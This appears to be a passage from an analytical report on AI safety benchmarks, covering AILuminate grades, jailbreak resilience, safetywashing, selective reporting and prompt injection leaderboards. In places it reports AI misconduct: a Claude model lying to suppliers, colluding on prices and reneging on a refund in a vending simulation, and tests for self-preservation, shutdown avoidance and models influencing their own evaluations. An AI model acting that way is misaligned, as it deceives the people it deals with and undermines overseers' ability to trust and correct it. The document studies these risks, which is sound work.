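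Ghosh and colleagues say that judges' errors are the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and that the margin of error around a score can span several grades. They argue that the problem is smaller than it looks because the judges are equally strict with the reference system. This is only partly right, because errors that affect every system equally still push the grades towards the middle. Suppose that 5% of the reference system's answers are truly harmful, that a new model's rate is 1%, and that the judges catch every harmful answer but also flag 10% of the harmless ones. The measured scores would be 14.5% and 10.9%. The new model gives harmful answers one-fifth as often, which should earn it a grade of Very Good, but its measured ratio is 0.75, so it is graded Good.

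The same errors make the top grade almost impossible to get. A score of 0.1% allows 12 violations in 12,000 answers. If the judges wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless answers, a flawless model would be recorded as having about 120 violations.

### The published grades

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English-language grades for fifteen systems. None is Excellent. Four are Very Good: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemma 2 9b and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE. Eight are Good, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Two models from the French company Mistral are Fair, and OLMo 7b, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, is Poor.

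Gemma 2 9b is small enough to run on a good home computer, yet it has a higher grade than GPT-4o, so a small developer could in principle outscore a large one. Grades also depend heavily on what MLCommons tests. Both Mistral models rose from Fair to Good when MLCommons added a filter that checks their output. Stanford HAI reports a grade of Very Good for Mistral Large with such safeguards, one step higher than on MLCommons' own list, so even a published grade may not be stable.

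All fifteen systems date from 2024, and the leading developers have since replaced them several times. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been benchmarked across the AILuminate family, but a grade can affect a developer's standing only if the graded system is named. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives named grades for only three systems. It also lists three that qualified for inclusion but were left out because their providers forbade benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. These come from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose staff helped to develop AILuminate.

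MLCommons warns that its tests have only "negative predictive power". A bad grade is evidence of a problem, but a good grade shows only that the test found no critical weakness.

### Scores under attack

A jailbreak is a message that a user writes to get around a model's safeguards. In October 2025 Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, presented a draft benchmark that adds well-known jailbreak techniques to prompts from AILuminate's practice set. Some techniques wrap the request in a template, such as a role-play, and others encode it or search automatically for wording that works. Because the judges and grade bands are the same with and without the attack, the two results are comparable. The paper calls the difference the Resilience Gap:

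Resilience Gap = share of safe answers normally − share of safe answers under attack

MLCommons tested 39 systems, and 35 received a lower grade under attack than on the ordinary test. Twenty-nine fell by one grade and six fell by two, five of them from Good to Poor. No system was graded above Good under attack. The other four kept their grades, but MLCommons reports that all 39 did worse under attack.

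A model with a smaller gap can still be much more dangerous. One that falls from 95% safe answers to 85% has a gap of ten points, while one that falls from 70% to 65% has a gap of only five but gives unsafe answers more than twice as often. The public results show that ordinary safety grades are fragile, but they don't help or hurt any particular developer, because MLCommons' policy is to keep results anonymous for benchmarks in development.

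Fixed lists of known attacks probably understate how vulnerable models are. In a pilot study described by Ghosh and colleagues, the company PRISM Eval used software to adapt its attacks to each model. The attacks' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment, and techniques that worked on one model often worked less well on another. Such differences between models could help to distinguish their developers. In 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold.

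### HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety's dashboard

HELM Safety, a suite of tests from Stanford University, scores a model by taking the mean of its results on five existing benchmarks. The best possible score is 1. BBQ tests for social bias, SimpleSafetyTests covers self-harm and abuse, HarmBench covers harassment and misinformation, AnthropicRedTeam consists of hostile conversations, and XSTest checks whether a model can refuse harmful requests without becoming unhelpful.

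According to Stanford HAI, most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98, which suggests that the test is close to saturation. A difference of 0.01 between two models may mean very little, even though an average with two decimal places looks more precise than AILuminate's grades.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, runs a dashboard that shows leading models' results on safety tests next to their results on capability tests. This layout makes it easier to notice when a model's safety score has risen only because the model is more capable.

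### Rare failures need many prompts

Leading models usually refuse plainly harmful requests, so many safety tests count rare events. Suppose one model gives 10 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts and another gives 15. The second fails half as often again, and a headline could call it 50% more dangerous. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and each model answers n prompts, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is:

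SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

Here the rates are 1% and 1.5%, and the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, the same as the difference between them. Two equally safe models would often differ by that much by chance. A difference is conventionally considered statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. With the same rates, each model would have to answer about 3,800 prompts to reach that threshold. Even then, a repeat of the test would have only a 50% chance of a significant result, and raising that to 80% would take about 7,700 prompts per model.

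Differences between models are easier to detect on a capability test. If one model solves 60% of 1,000 problems and another solves 65%, the difference is about 2.3 standard errors, which is statistically significant. The five extra harmful answers in the safety test are a larger proportional change than these fifty extra solutions, but a much smaller absolute difference.

The problem grows as models improve. If both failure rates are halved, to 0.5% and 0.75%, the test needs about twice as many prompts to tell the models apart. The calculation slightly overstates the number needed because it treats the two sets of answers as independent. Models usually get the same prompts, and if they tend to fail on the same ones, comparing their answers prompt by prompt can detect a smaller difference.

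AILuminate's overall score is based on 12,000 prompts, enough that the judges' errors matter more than the sample size. The grade for each hazard is based on only 1,000. To be graded Excellent on a hazard, a model can have at most one violation, a rate of 0.1%. Even with perfect judges, a model whose true failure rate was twice that limit, 0.2%, would get that grade about 41% of the time.

Testers can write harder prompts, which make failures more common and therefore easier to compare. But a harder test measures behaviour under more unusual conditions, and someone has to decide how much those conditions matter.

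### People disagree about harm

More prompts don't help if people disagree about which answers are harmful. In a 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that 94% came with some disclosure of uncertainty about their labels, a figure taken here from *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026). That paper adds that benchmark developers often set a minimum level of agreement between raters and drop the borderline cases. This makes the labels more reliable, but the remaining cases are likely to be the obvious ones, which most leading models already handle well. Developers may differ most on the discarded cases.

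Li and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One worked on mental health and used expert annotators, who needed several training sessions and rounds of labelling. He said even clinical psychiatrists "struggled to identify harm" in their own field, and he treated disagreement as a problem to solve before the benchmark could be useful. Another developer thought safety was subjective and disagreement was informative, since stereotypes that matter in one culture may not matter in another. Five interviews are too few to establish how common either view is. The two views lead to different scores, however, because the first developer would look for one correct label, while the second might report how a model does by the standards of several groups, which is fairer but much harder to turn into a ranking.

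A majority vote gives an answer a single label even when raters disagree, so the label can depend on who is on the panel. Suppose 60% of all qualified raters would call an answer harmful. A panel of three chosen at random would call it harmful about 65% of the time, and roughly one panel in three would label it not harmful. AILuminate's guidelines tell raters to judge by the written policy and set aside their own views, which should reduce disagreement among them, but people can still disagree about the policy itself. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it was written to US cultural norms and without a public comment period.

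### A model can score well by refusing

On AILuminate, a model gets credit for any answer that does not break the rules. A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every prompt would have no violations and, if the judges were accurate, would be the first system to earn Excellent. The benchmark would not show that this program is useless, because it contains only prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

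HELM Safety guards against over-refusal with XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. XSTest makes up a fifth of the average, so a model can lose up to 0.2 on it. Because most recent models are within 0.08 of one another, even moderate over-refusal could move a developer down several places.

Cecchini and colleagues (2024), whose work Stanford HAI summarizes, compared eleven models on several qualities. GPT-4 scored highest for accuracy, while Meta's much smaller Llama 2 7B scored highest for avoiding toxic content, at 0.98, because it was the most likely to refuse. Customers dislike needless refusals, which limits how far a developer can raise its safety score through refusals. But a buyer who looks only at that score can't tell whether a model is careful or merely unhelpful.

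### The safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, led by the Center for AI Safety, asked whether safety benchmarks actually measured safety. More capable models tend to do better on most tests, so a safety score might rise simply because a developer had trained a larger model. The researchers used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety.

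They first needed a single measure of capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have the same mean and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ the list of weights, the capability score of model i is:

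Capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so a model that was good at one task was usually good at the others. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a very small version of Qwen 1.5 scored −7.56.

Next they ran the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing some scores so that higher always meant safer. For each benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety and capability scores, which measures how similarly the two scores rank the models. It is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They considered anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

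| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Reading long texts, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Satisfying human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Difficult science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Satisfying human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
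| Fairness in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

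Scores on about half of the benchmarks closely followed capability. TruthfulQA, which researchers often used to measure honesty, ranked the models in nearly the same order as the capability score. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a more knowledgeable model, and correctly announce that the model was more truthful, without having done anything specifically for safety.

Two benchmarks on the same subject could correlate with capability in opposite directions. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises what people consider wrong, and capable models are good at that. MACHIAVELLI tests how a model acts in a game, and capable models did somewhat worse. BBQ, the bias test in HELM Safety, has one set of questions without enough information to answer and another with enough. The correlation with capability was −37.3% for the first set and 76.8% for the second, which is closer to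 an ordinary reading test. The BBQ paper presented the second set as a comparison for the first, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for using the second set as a safety measure.

Their clearest example concerns calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of it, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, and the reason is in the formula. If c is the model's confidence and a(c) is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, the score is the average of two terms:

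Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c) × (1 − a(c))

The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and a second term that depends only on accuracy and shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05. Lower is better, so the second model looks five times better calibrated. Measuring only the calibration error removes this problem. The square root of that error had a correlation of just 20.1% with accuracy.

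The paper acknowledges that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that gave random scores would have one too. A property can be important even if its benchmark has a high correlation, which may mean that ordinary progress will improve it. The figures are also imprecise because they cover only 26 models. A true correlation could easily be 30 points away from a measured value of 30%, but the contrast between TruthfulQA and the jailbreak tests is too large for this imprecision to explain.

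A strong negative correlation between safety scores and capability creates a different problem for anyone who wants developers to compete on safety. On WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful for making weapons, the least capable model usually gets the best safety score. A developer can't pass off capability as safety on such a test, but it also can't get the top score without making its model less knowledgeable or finding a way to remove only the dangerous knowledge.

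The later AILuminate grades, which put Gemma 2 9b above GPT-4o, fit the study's finding that resistance to harmful requests does not simply follow capability. Li and colleagues cite the study among the reasons to doubt that a high safety score reflects real safety. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), Barrios and Barrios show that a benchmark can also mislead for reasons unrelated to capability. They examined six benchmarks that ask whether a request is safe in the scene shown in a picture. In the chat part of one, MSSBench, the unsafe pictures tended to be larger. A rule that called every picture with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe was right 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%. When they removed the size difference, the rule did no better than chance. They found no similar clue in the image files of the other five benchmarks.

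The most disputable part of *Safetywashing* is its conclusion that alignment theory, which reasons from possible future dangers to research problems, is counterproductive. Even if correlations among models from 2024 show that a benchmark fails to isolate the danger its designers had in mind, the danger may still be real and worth thinking about. The paper's practical advice, which doesn't depend on that conclusion, is that creators of new safety benchmarks should publish the benchmarks' correlation with capability. Readers could then see how much of a developer's lead in safety reflects greater capability.

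## Which safety results developers publish

A safety result can give a developer standing only if people can see it and compare it with rivals' results. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of that year's AI Index, shows that this seldom happens. It covers one recent model from each of seven developers and records which models have published scores on each of nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks of "responsible AI", a broad term that includes safety, security, fairness and honesty.

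| Model | Developer | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | Mistral | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 0 | 0 |

Developers filled 36 of the 63 cells in the capability table and only five of the 63 in the responsible AI table. xAI reported nothing in either. The capability table includes GPQA, AIME 2025, SWE-bench Verified, ARC-AGI-2, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, along with tests of general knowledge, image understanding and tool use.

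The responsible-AI list is more mixed. BBQ tests for social bias and SimpleQA for factual accuracy. HarmBench, StrongREJECT and Toxic WildChat test how a model handles harmful requests or toxic conversations. Cybench and WMDP measure skill at hacking and knowledge useful for making weapons. MakeMePay and MakeMeSay test whether a model can manipulate another model into giving it money or saying a particular word. OpenAI published both manipulation tests in its open collection, but StrongREJECT was the only benchmark on the list that it reported for GPT-5.2.

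Even a full row would not have been enough to rank the developers by safety, because a high Cybench score means more danger, while a high SimpleQA score may just mean the model knows more. The list also leaves out AILuminate, whose grades come from MLCommons, not the developers.

### Safety tests outside the table

Developers test for safety far more than the empty cells in the table suggest. Stanford HAI points out that they run internal evaluations and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, but rarely publish the results on a common set of benchmarks. One Anthropic system card, for example, has separate sections on harmful requests, long conversations, child safety, political bias, false premises and the malicious use of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The table doesn't reflect most of this work. Readers can learn a great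 deal about the model from the system card, but they can't tell whether a competitor's model would have done better on the same tests.

Outsiders also publish safety scores, and they publish more of them than developers do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The developer was the only source of a model's score 12.5% of the time on general benchmarks, 15.1% on benchmarks for agents, and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The collection draws partly on public leaderboards, which probably inflates the outsiders' share, but the difference between safety benchmarks and the other two kinds is large.

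These outside scores would be more useful if people could check them against one another. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. They also found that in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Such disagreements are hard to resolve because few reports give the settings needed to repeat a test.

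The websites that most shape opinion of a new model publish few safety results. Stanford HAI names Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI's benchmarking site and Arena, and reports that the vast majority of their evaluations concern reasoning, coding, mathematics or work with images. It attributes this partly to the fact that safety measures depend on how a model is used. A fairness measure that suits a hiring tool, for example, may make no sense in a clinic. That explanation is weaker for jailbreaks, because resistance to them matters in almost any product, yet developers still differ widely in whether and how they report it.

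### Why no shared safety benchmark has emerged

Developers have many safety benchmarks to choose from. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 released since 2018, including 57 from 2023, and classifies only seven as popular. The rest are mostly small research projects. The catalogue lists the online code for 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale, and 165 work only in English.

Three of the benchmarks report a "safety score", but the term means something different in each. In NESSiE it is the rate at which a model withholds information it has been told not to reveal. In CASTLE it gives equal weight to several aspects of safety for an individual user, and in MedSafetyBench it is a weighted measure of medical safety. A model that scores 90% on one of them could therefore be better or worse than a model that scores 80% on another.

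"Attack success rate" is also ambiguous, though it sounds more precise. Some benchmarks divide successful attacks by total attempts, and others count each strategy only once. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts using 20 strategies, and only one strategy works, succeeding in all 30 of its attempts. The success rate is 30% by the first method and 5% by the second.

NESSiE also shows how the choice of metric can change a conclusion. It pairs a task in which the model should withhold information with one in which it should provide it, and its joint score counts only the pairs where the model succeeds at both. A model that refuses everything gets a joint score of zero. A model that succeeds at each kind of task 90% of the time could get a joint score as low as 80% if its failures never fall on the same pair.

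Solanke gives examples of conflicting definitions but no systematic count, so the catalogue shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Inconsistent definitions can't be the whole explanation, because capability benchmarks also use vague terms such as "accuracy", and developers still settled on a few benchmarks that everyone recognises.

Interviews with five benchmark developers by Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University suggest another reason: the people who build safety benchmarks often never find out whether anyone uses them. One had put his work online and presented it at a conference, but said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used." He had meant to keep improving it, but without feedback he saw little reason to. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark. He gave each dataset an expected expiry date because he assumed models would learn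 any prompt soon after he published it. A neglected benchmark becomes less useful, which gives AI developers even less reason to adopt it.

Participants who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on red-teaming, logs of real use and user complaints, all of which they could update as products changed. This may well be the better way to find faults, since a company that runs a mental health chatbot will learn more from its own users' conversations than from a fixed list of prompts. But the results stay inside the company, so they don't improve its standing or give rivals a result to beat. One participant thought companies published safety benchmarks mainly "as a part of PR campaign".

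Li and colleagues recruited their five participants mainly through their own contacts and social media. They identify the participants only as working in industry or academia, so some or all may have worked outside the leading developers. The finding about internal tests is better supported than the complaint about missing feedback, because an earlier study of benchmark users, by Hardy and colleagues in 2025, found the same preference. The complaint appears to be new and so far rests on these interviews.

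### How every developer can claim to lead

Without a shared benchmark, each developer can choose which results to publish. Suppose that five developers have equally safe models and that ten benchmarks rank them independently, with no ties. A developer has a one-in-five chance of ranking first on any one benchmark, and a four-in-five chance of not doing so. The chance that it ranks first on at least one of the ten is:

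P(first at least once) = 1 − (4/5)¹⁰ ≈ 89%

On average, between four and five of the developers can claim first place on at least one evaluation, and there is a 52% chance that all five can. Each claim would be true, even though none of the models is safer than the others.

Developers' freedom to choose which results to publish can also hide a real difference in safety. Suppose one developer is safer than the rest and has a 40% chance of winning each benchmark, while each of the other four has a 15% chance. If all five had agreed on a single benchmark beforehand, the safer developer would be almost three times as likely to win as any particular rival. If each developer may instead pick its best result out of ten, the safer one has a win to announce 99% of the time and each rival has one 80% of the time, so a reader learns very little from such an announcement.

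Real benchmarks overlap, which makes the problem smaller. If all ten benchmarks ranked the models identically, only one developer could claim to lead. But besides choosing the benchmark, a developer can decide how many attempts an attacker gets, whether to switch on extra safeguards, and which of a rival's models to compare with its own.

Developers can produce this pattern without bad faith, simply by publishing the tests they care about most and have worked hardest to pass. The usual check on this is embarrassment over a missing result. By late 2025, a laboratory that left out its ARC-AGI score could expect questions, but no safety benchmark was well enough established for its omission to look suspicious.

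### Charts of prompt injection

Prompt injection is the nearest thing to an exception. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read during a task, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. An agent that obeys might send the user's files to a stranger. The victim is usually the customer, so developers have a commercial reason to advertise their agents' resistance.

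Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", quoted the company's claim that the model was "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model". An accompanying chart showed how often attacks succeeded in a test by the security company Gray Swan. Baack and colleagues found no safety benchmarks in that year's launch announcements, but they may have classified this test differently. The figures below for rival models come from the chart, and those for Anthropic's model come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

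| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Thinking | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Anthropic's Opus 4.5 leads in every column, but its lead depends on the number of attempts. It failed a little more than a third as often as GPT-5.1 against a single attack, and almost three-quarters as often against an attacker with 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of working, about 99% of attackers would have succeeded within 100 attempts. The measured figure was 63%, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

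A larger test in March 2026 supported the same conclusion. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported on a public competition that Gray Swan ran with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

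Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in the Gray Swan test reported in its launch post and 0.5% of the time in a Gray Swan competition. The launch-post test used what The Decoder describes as "very strong" attacks, while the competition counted every attempt, including amateurs' failed experiments. Neither figure predicts how often a real agent will be hijacked. But Anthropic's lead is harder to dismiss as selective reporting because rivals helped organise one of the tests.

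Anthropic has kept publishing these comparisons. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from another Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark (the best model from any other developer) and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also reported a rate of zero for its products, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated as a possible breakthrough. The article added that the zero applied only with a mode that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions, so it measured the whole product and not the model alone.

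Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gives more detail about attacks than those for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, according to a VentureBeat comparison. Anthropic published attack success rates for different kinds of agent, for up to 200 attempts, with and without safeguards. No attack worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts without safeguards, and 57.1% succeeded with them. OpenAI published benchmark scores without this breakdown, and Google reported improvements over its earlier models but no absolute rates.

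However, publishing detailed results can attract critical coverage. The Decoder's headline on Opus 4.5 said that the model beat its rivals but still fell to strong attacks "alarmingly often", based on Anthropic's own chart. A developer that publishes only a general statement about improved security gives journalists no such data. Anthropic is also selective about what it publishes. It dropped its measure of direct prompt injection, in which the user types the malicious instructions, arguing that hidden instructions matter more to businesses. VentureBeat found the reasoning sound but noted that the change makes results harder to compare from year to year.

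### Anthropic's claim for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes the model as having "an overall safety profile as good as, or better than, any other frontier model". No leading developer has sought standing through safety more directly. A claim about overall safety is much harder to support than one about a single kind of attack.

The post has a table of capability scores for Opus 4.6 and its rivals, and reports that Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.2 by about 144 rating points on one test of office work. Its safety chart, however, compares only Claude models, using results from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which looks for deception, flattery, encouragement of users' delusions and cooperation with misuse. The post also states that Opus 4.6 refuses harmless requests less often than any other recent Claude model, but does not compare it with other developers'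 models on this measure. The post refers readers to the system card for the full evidence, but someone who reads only the announcement has to take the comparison with the rest of the industry on trust.

Anthropic is also more cautious in the system card than in the launch post. In the system card, it reports that misaligned behaviour was about as rare overall as in Opus 4.5, but that some kinds had increased. In the launch post, which far more people will read, it says only that the new model is "just as well-aligned as its predecessor".

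Critics have mostly objected to who did the testing. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, endorses a complaint by the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models did much of the evaluation themselves. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic acknowledged that it used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that ran the tests, and that a misaligned model could in principle influence its own results, though the company did not think this had happened. Fathom's *Opus 4.6* argues that the release shows why independent verification is needed. Fathom campaigns for such verification, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives, since nobody outside Anthropic could easily confirm a claim about the whole industry.

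Outside tests can also reveal behaviour that a summary of overall safety omits. The research company Andon Labs had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending machine business with the aim of making money. *Alignment and Safety Benchmarks are Cope, and Bring Complacency*, a blog post by edwardf8, reports that the model lied to suppliers, colluded on prices and promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay. The blogger, who admits to being new to the field, concludes that safety benchmarks are mostly capability benchmarks in disguise. One simulation can't establish that, and it doesn't show that rival models would have behaved better. Anthropic's claim could be true even if all the leading models behave badly when told to maximise profit.

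### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

A developer's safety comparison is more convincing when a competitor runs the tests. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and on 27 August they published the results together. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which tested OpenAI's models for flattery, whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and human oversight. The researchers used simulated scenarios, often with long conversations, and switched off some of the safeguards that normally surround the models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests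 expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than Claude. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted that the two reports found flaws in both companies' models.

Anthropic's favorable safety finding about o3 deserves more weight than praise for its own model would, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to prefer a different result. The finding also gave OpenAI a good safety result from a competitor, which OpenAI could not have produced alone.

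The exercise did not produce a ranking, because each company used its own tests. Anthropic explained that designing such scenarios involves more choices than any single team can explore. This makes exchanging results useful, but it also means that two teams' results are likely to differ. The companies had agreed to the exercise in advance and tested models that were already public, so neither risked having to delay a launch. OpenAI's report described faults in its older models, but its introduction also promoted GPT-5, which the company had since released, as substantially less prone to flattery and hallucination (making up facts).

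### STREAM and the detail in model reports

Results from different developers would be easier to compare if their reports explained how they had tested. In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard that works as a checklist. Its first version covers benchmarks of a model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. It asks a developer to explain:

- which threat the test is relevant to, with an example question;
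- how many questions there were and how the developer graded them;
- which version of the model it tested, and how it tried to bring out the model's full ability;
- the scores, with their margins of error;
- how human experts or another point of comparison performed;
- what it concluded, and what result would have changed its mind.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two of the researchers assessed each test separately, and all three settled disagreements together. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the remaining seven. For the test it covered best, OpenAI's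 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google's 5 of 19, counting those met only in part.

Some of the omissions affected what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which a model picks the one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a format in which a model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran the test that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

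Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had faced a harder format on one test. Google's scores were consistent both with the model being better than its last model and with it being better than experts, which are very different messages about a biological risk.

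The comparison has limits. McCaslin helped write both the standard and the assessment. The three reports came out before STREAM, so they didn't break any rule their writers knew of. They were also among the most detailed available, while some other companies had published no report for their main model, or too little about these tests to assess. STREAM also rates the reporting, not the model, so a report on a dangerous model could meet every criterion.

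Eight of the criteria were each fully met by at least one report, so the other developers could meet them by copying a competitor. The criteria that no report fully met may be harder to meet. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers had tried to bring out the model's ability, or named a specific result that would have overturned its conclusion. If a report doesn't name such a result, a reader can't tell whether the developer would have called the model safe whatever the tests had found.

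## When a dangerous result raises a developer's standing

When a model beats human experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, the result raises concern about biological weapons but also shows the model's skill in laboratory work. Testers mean a high score on any dangerous-capability evaluation as a warning, but a customer or investor can reasonably take it as proof of technical strength. This ambiguity is greatest in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both attacking and repairing it.

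### From early warning to measure of progress

Beth Barnes, who founded the group that became METR, wanted such tests to give early warning. In 2023 her team was testing whether a language model could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and avoid shutdown. The model failed badly, but the team wanted to know how close later models were to succeeding. Barnes expected the tests to make developers less likely to release a dangerous model in the belief that it was safe. She also thought developers could agree in advance on what to do when a model reached a given threshold, so that none would take a risk for fear that a rival would take it first. But she worried that people would try to raise the score even though it measured something bad.

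METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, came out of this line of work. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, that take them from a few seconds to many hours. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *b* is how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes and 20% of those that take four hours. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works, since a model may finish an hour-long task in two minutes.

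In its first results, published in March 2025, METR estimated the best model's horizon at about an hour and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Forecasters began to extend this trend to estimate when AI could do research on its own. Someone worried about models that copy themselves will take a longer horizon to mean there is less time to prepare, while an investor will take it to mean that customers can hand more work to the product.

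Governments have taken up the same kind of measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before release, calculates time horizons for hacking tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7 months. At the first rate they would grow nearly threefold in a year, and at the second nearly sixfold. The British technology ministry, DSIT, listed the eight-month figure among its headline findings on the pace of AI in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Later, a commentator in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* used a doubling time of four months to urge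 business leaders to improve their defences.

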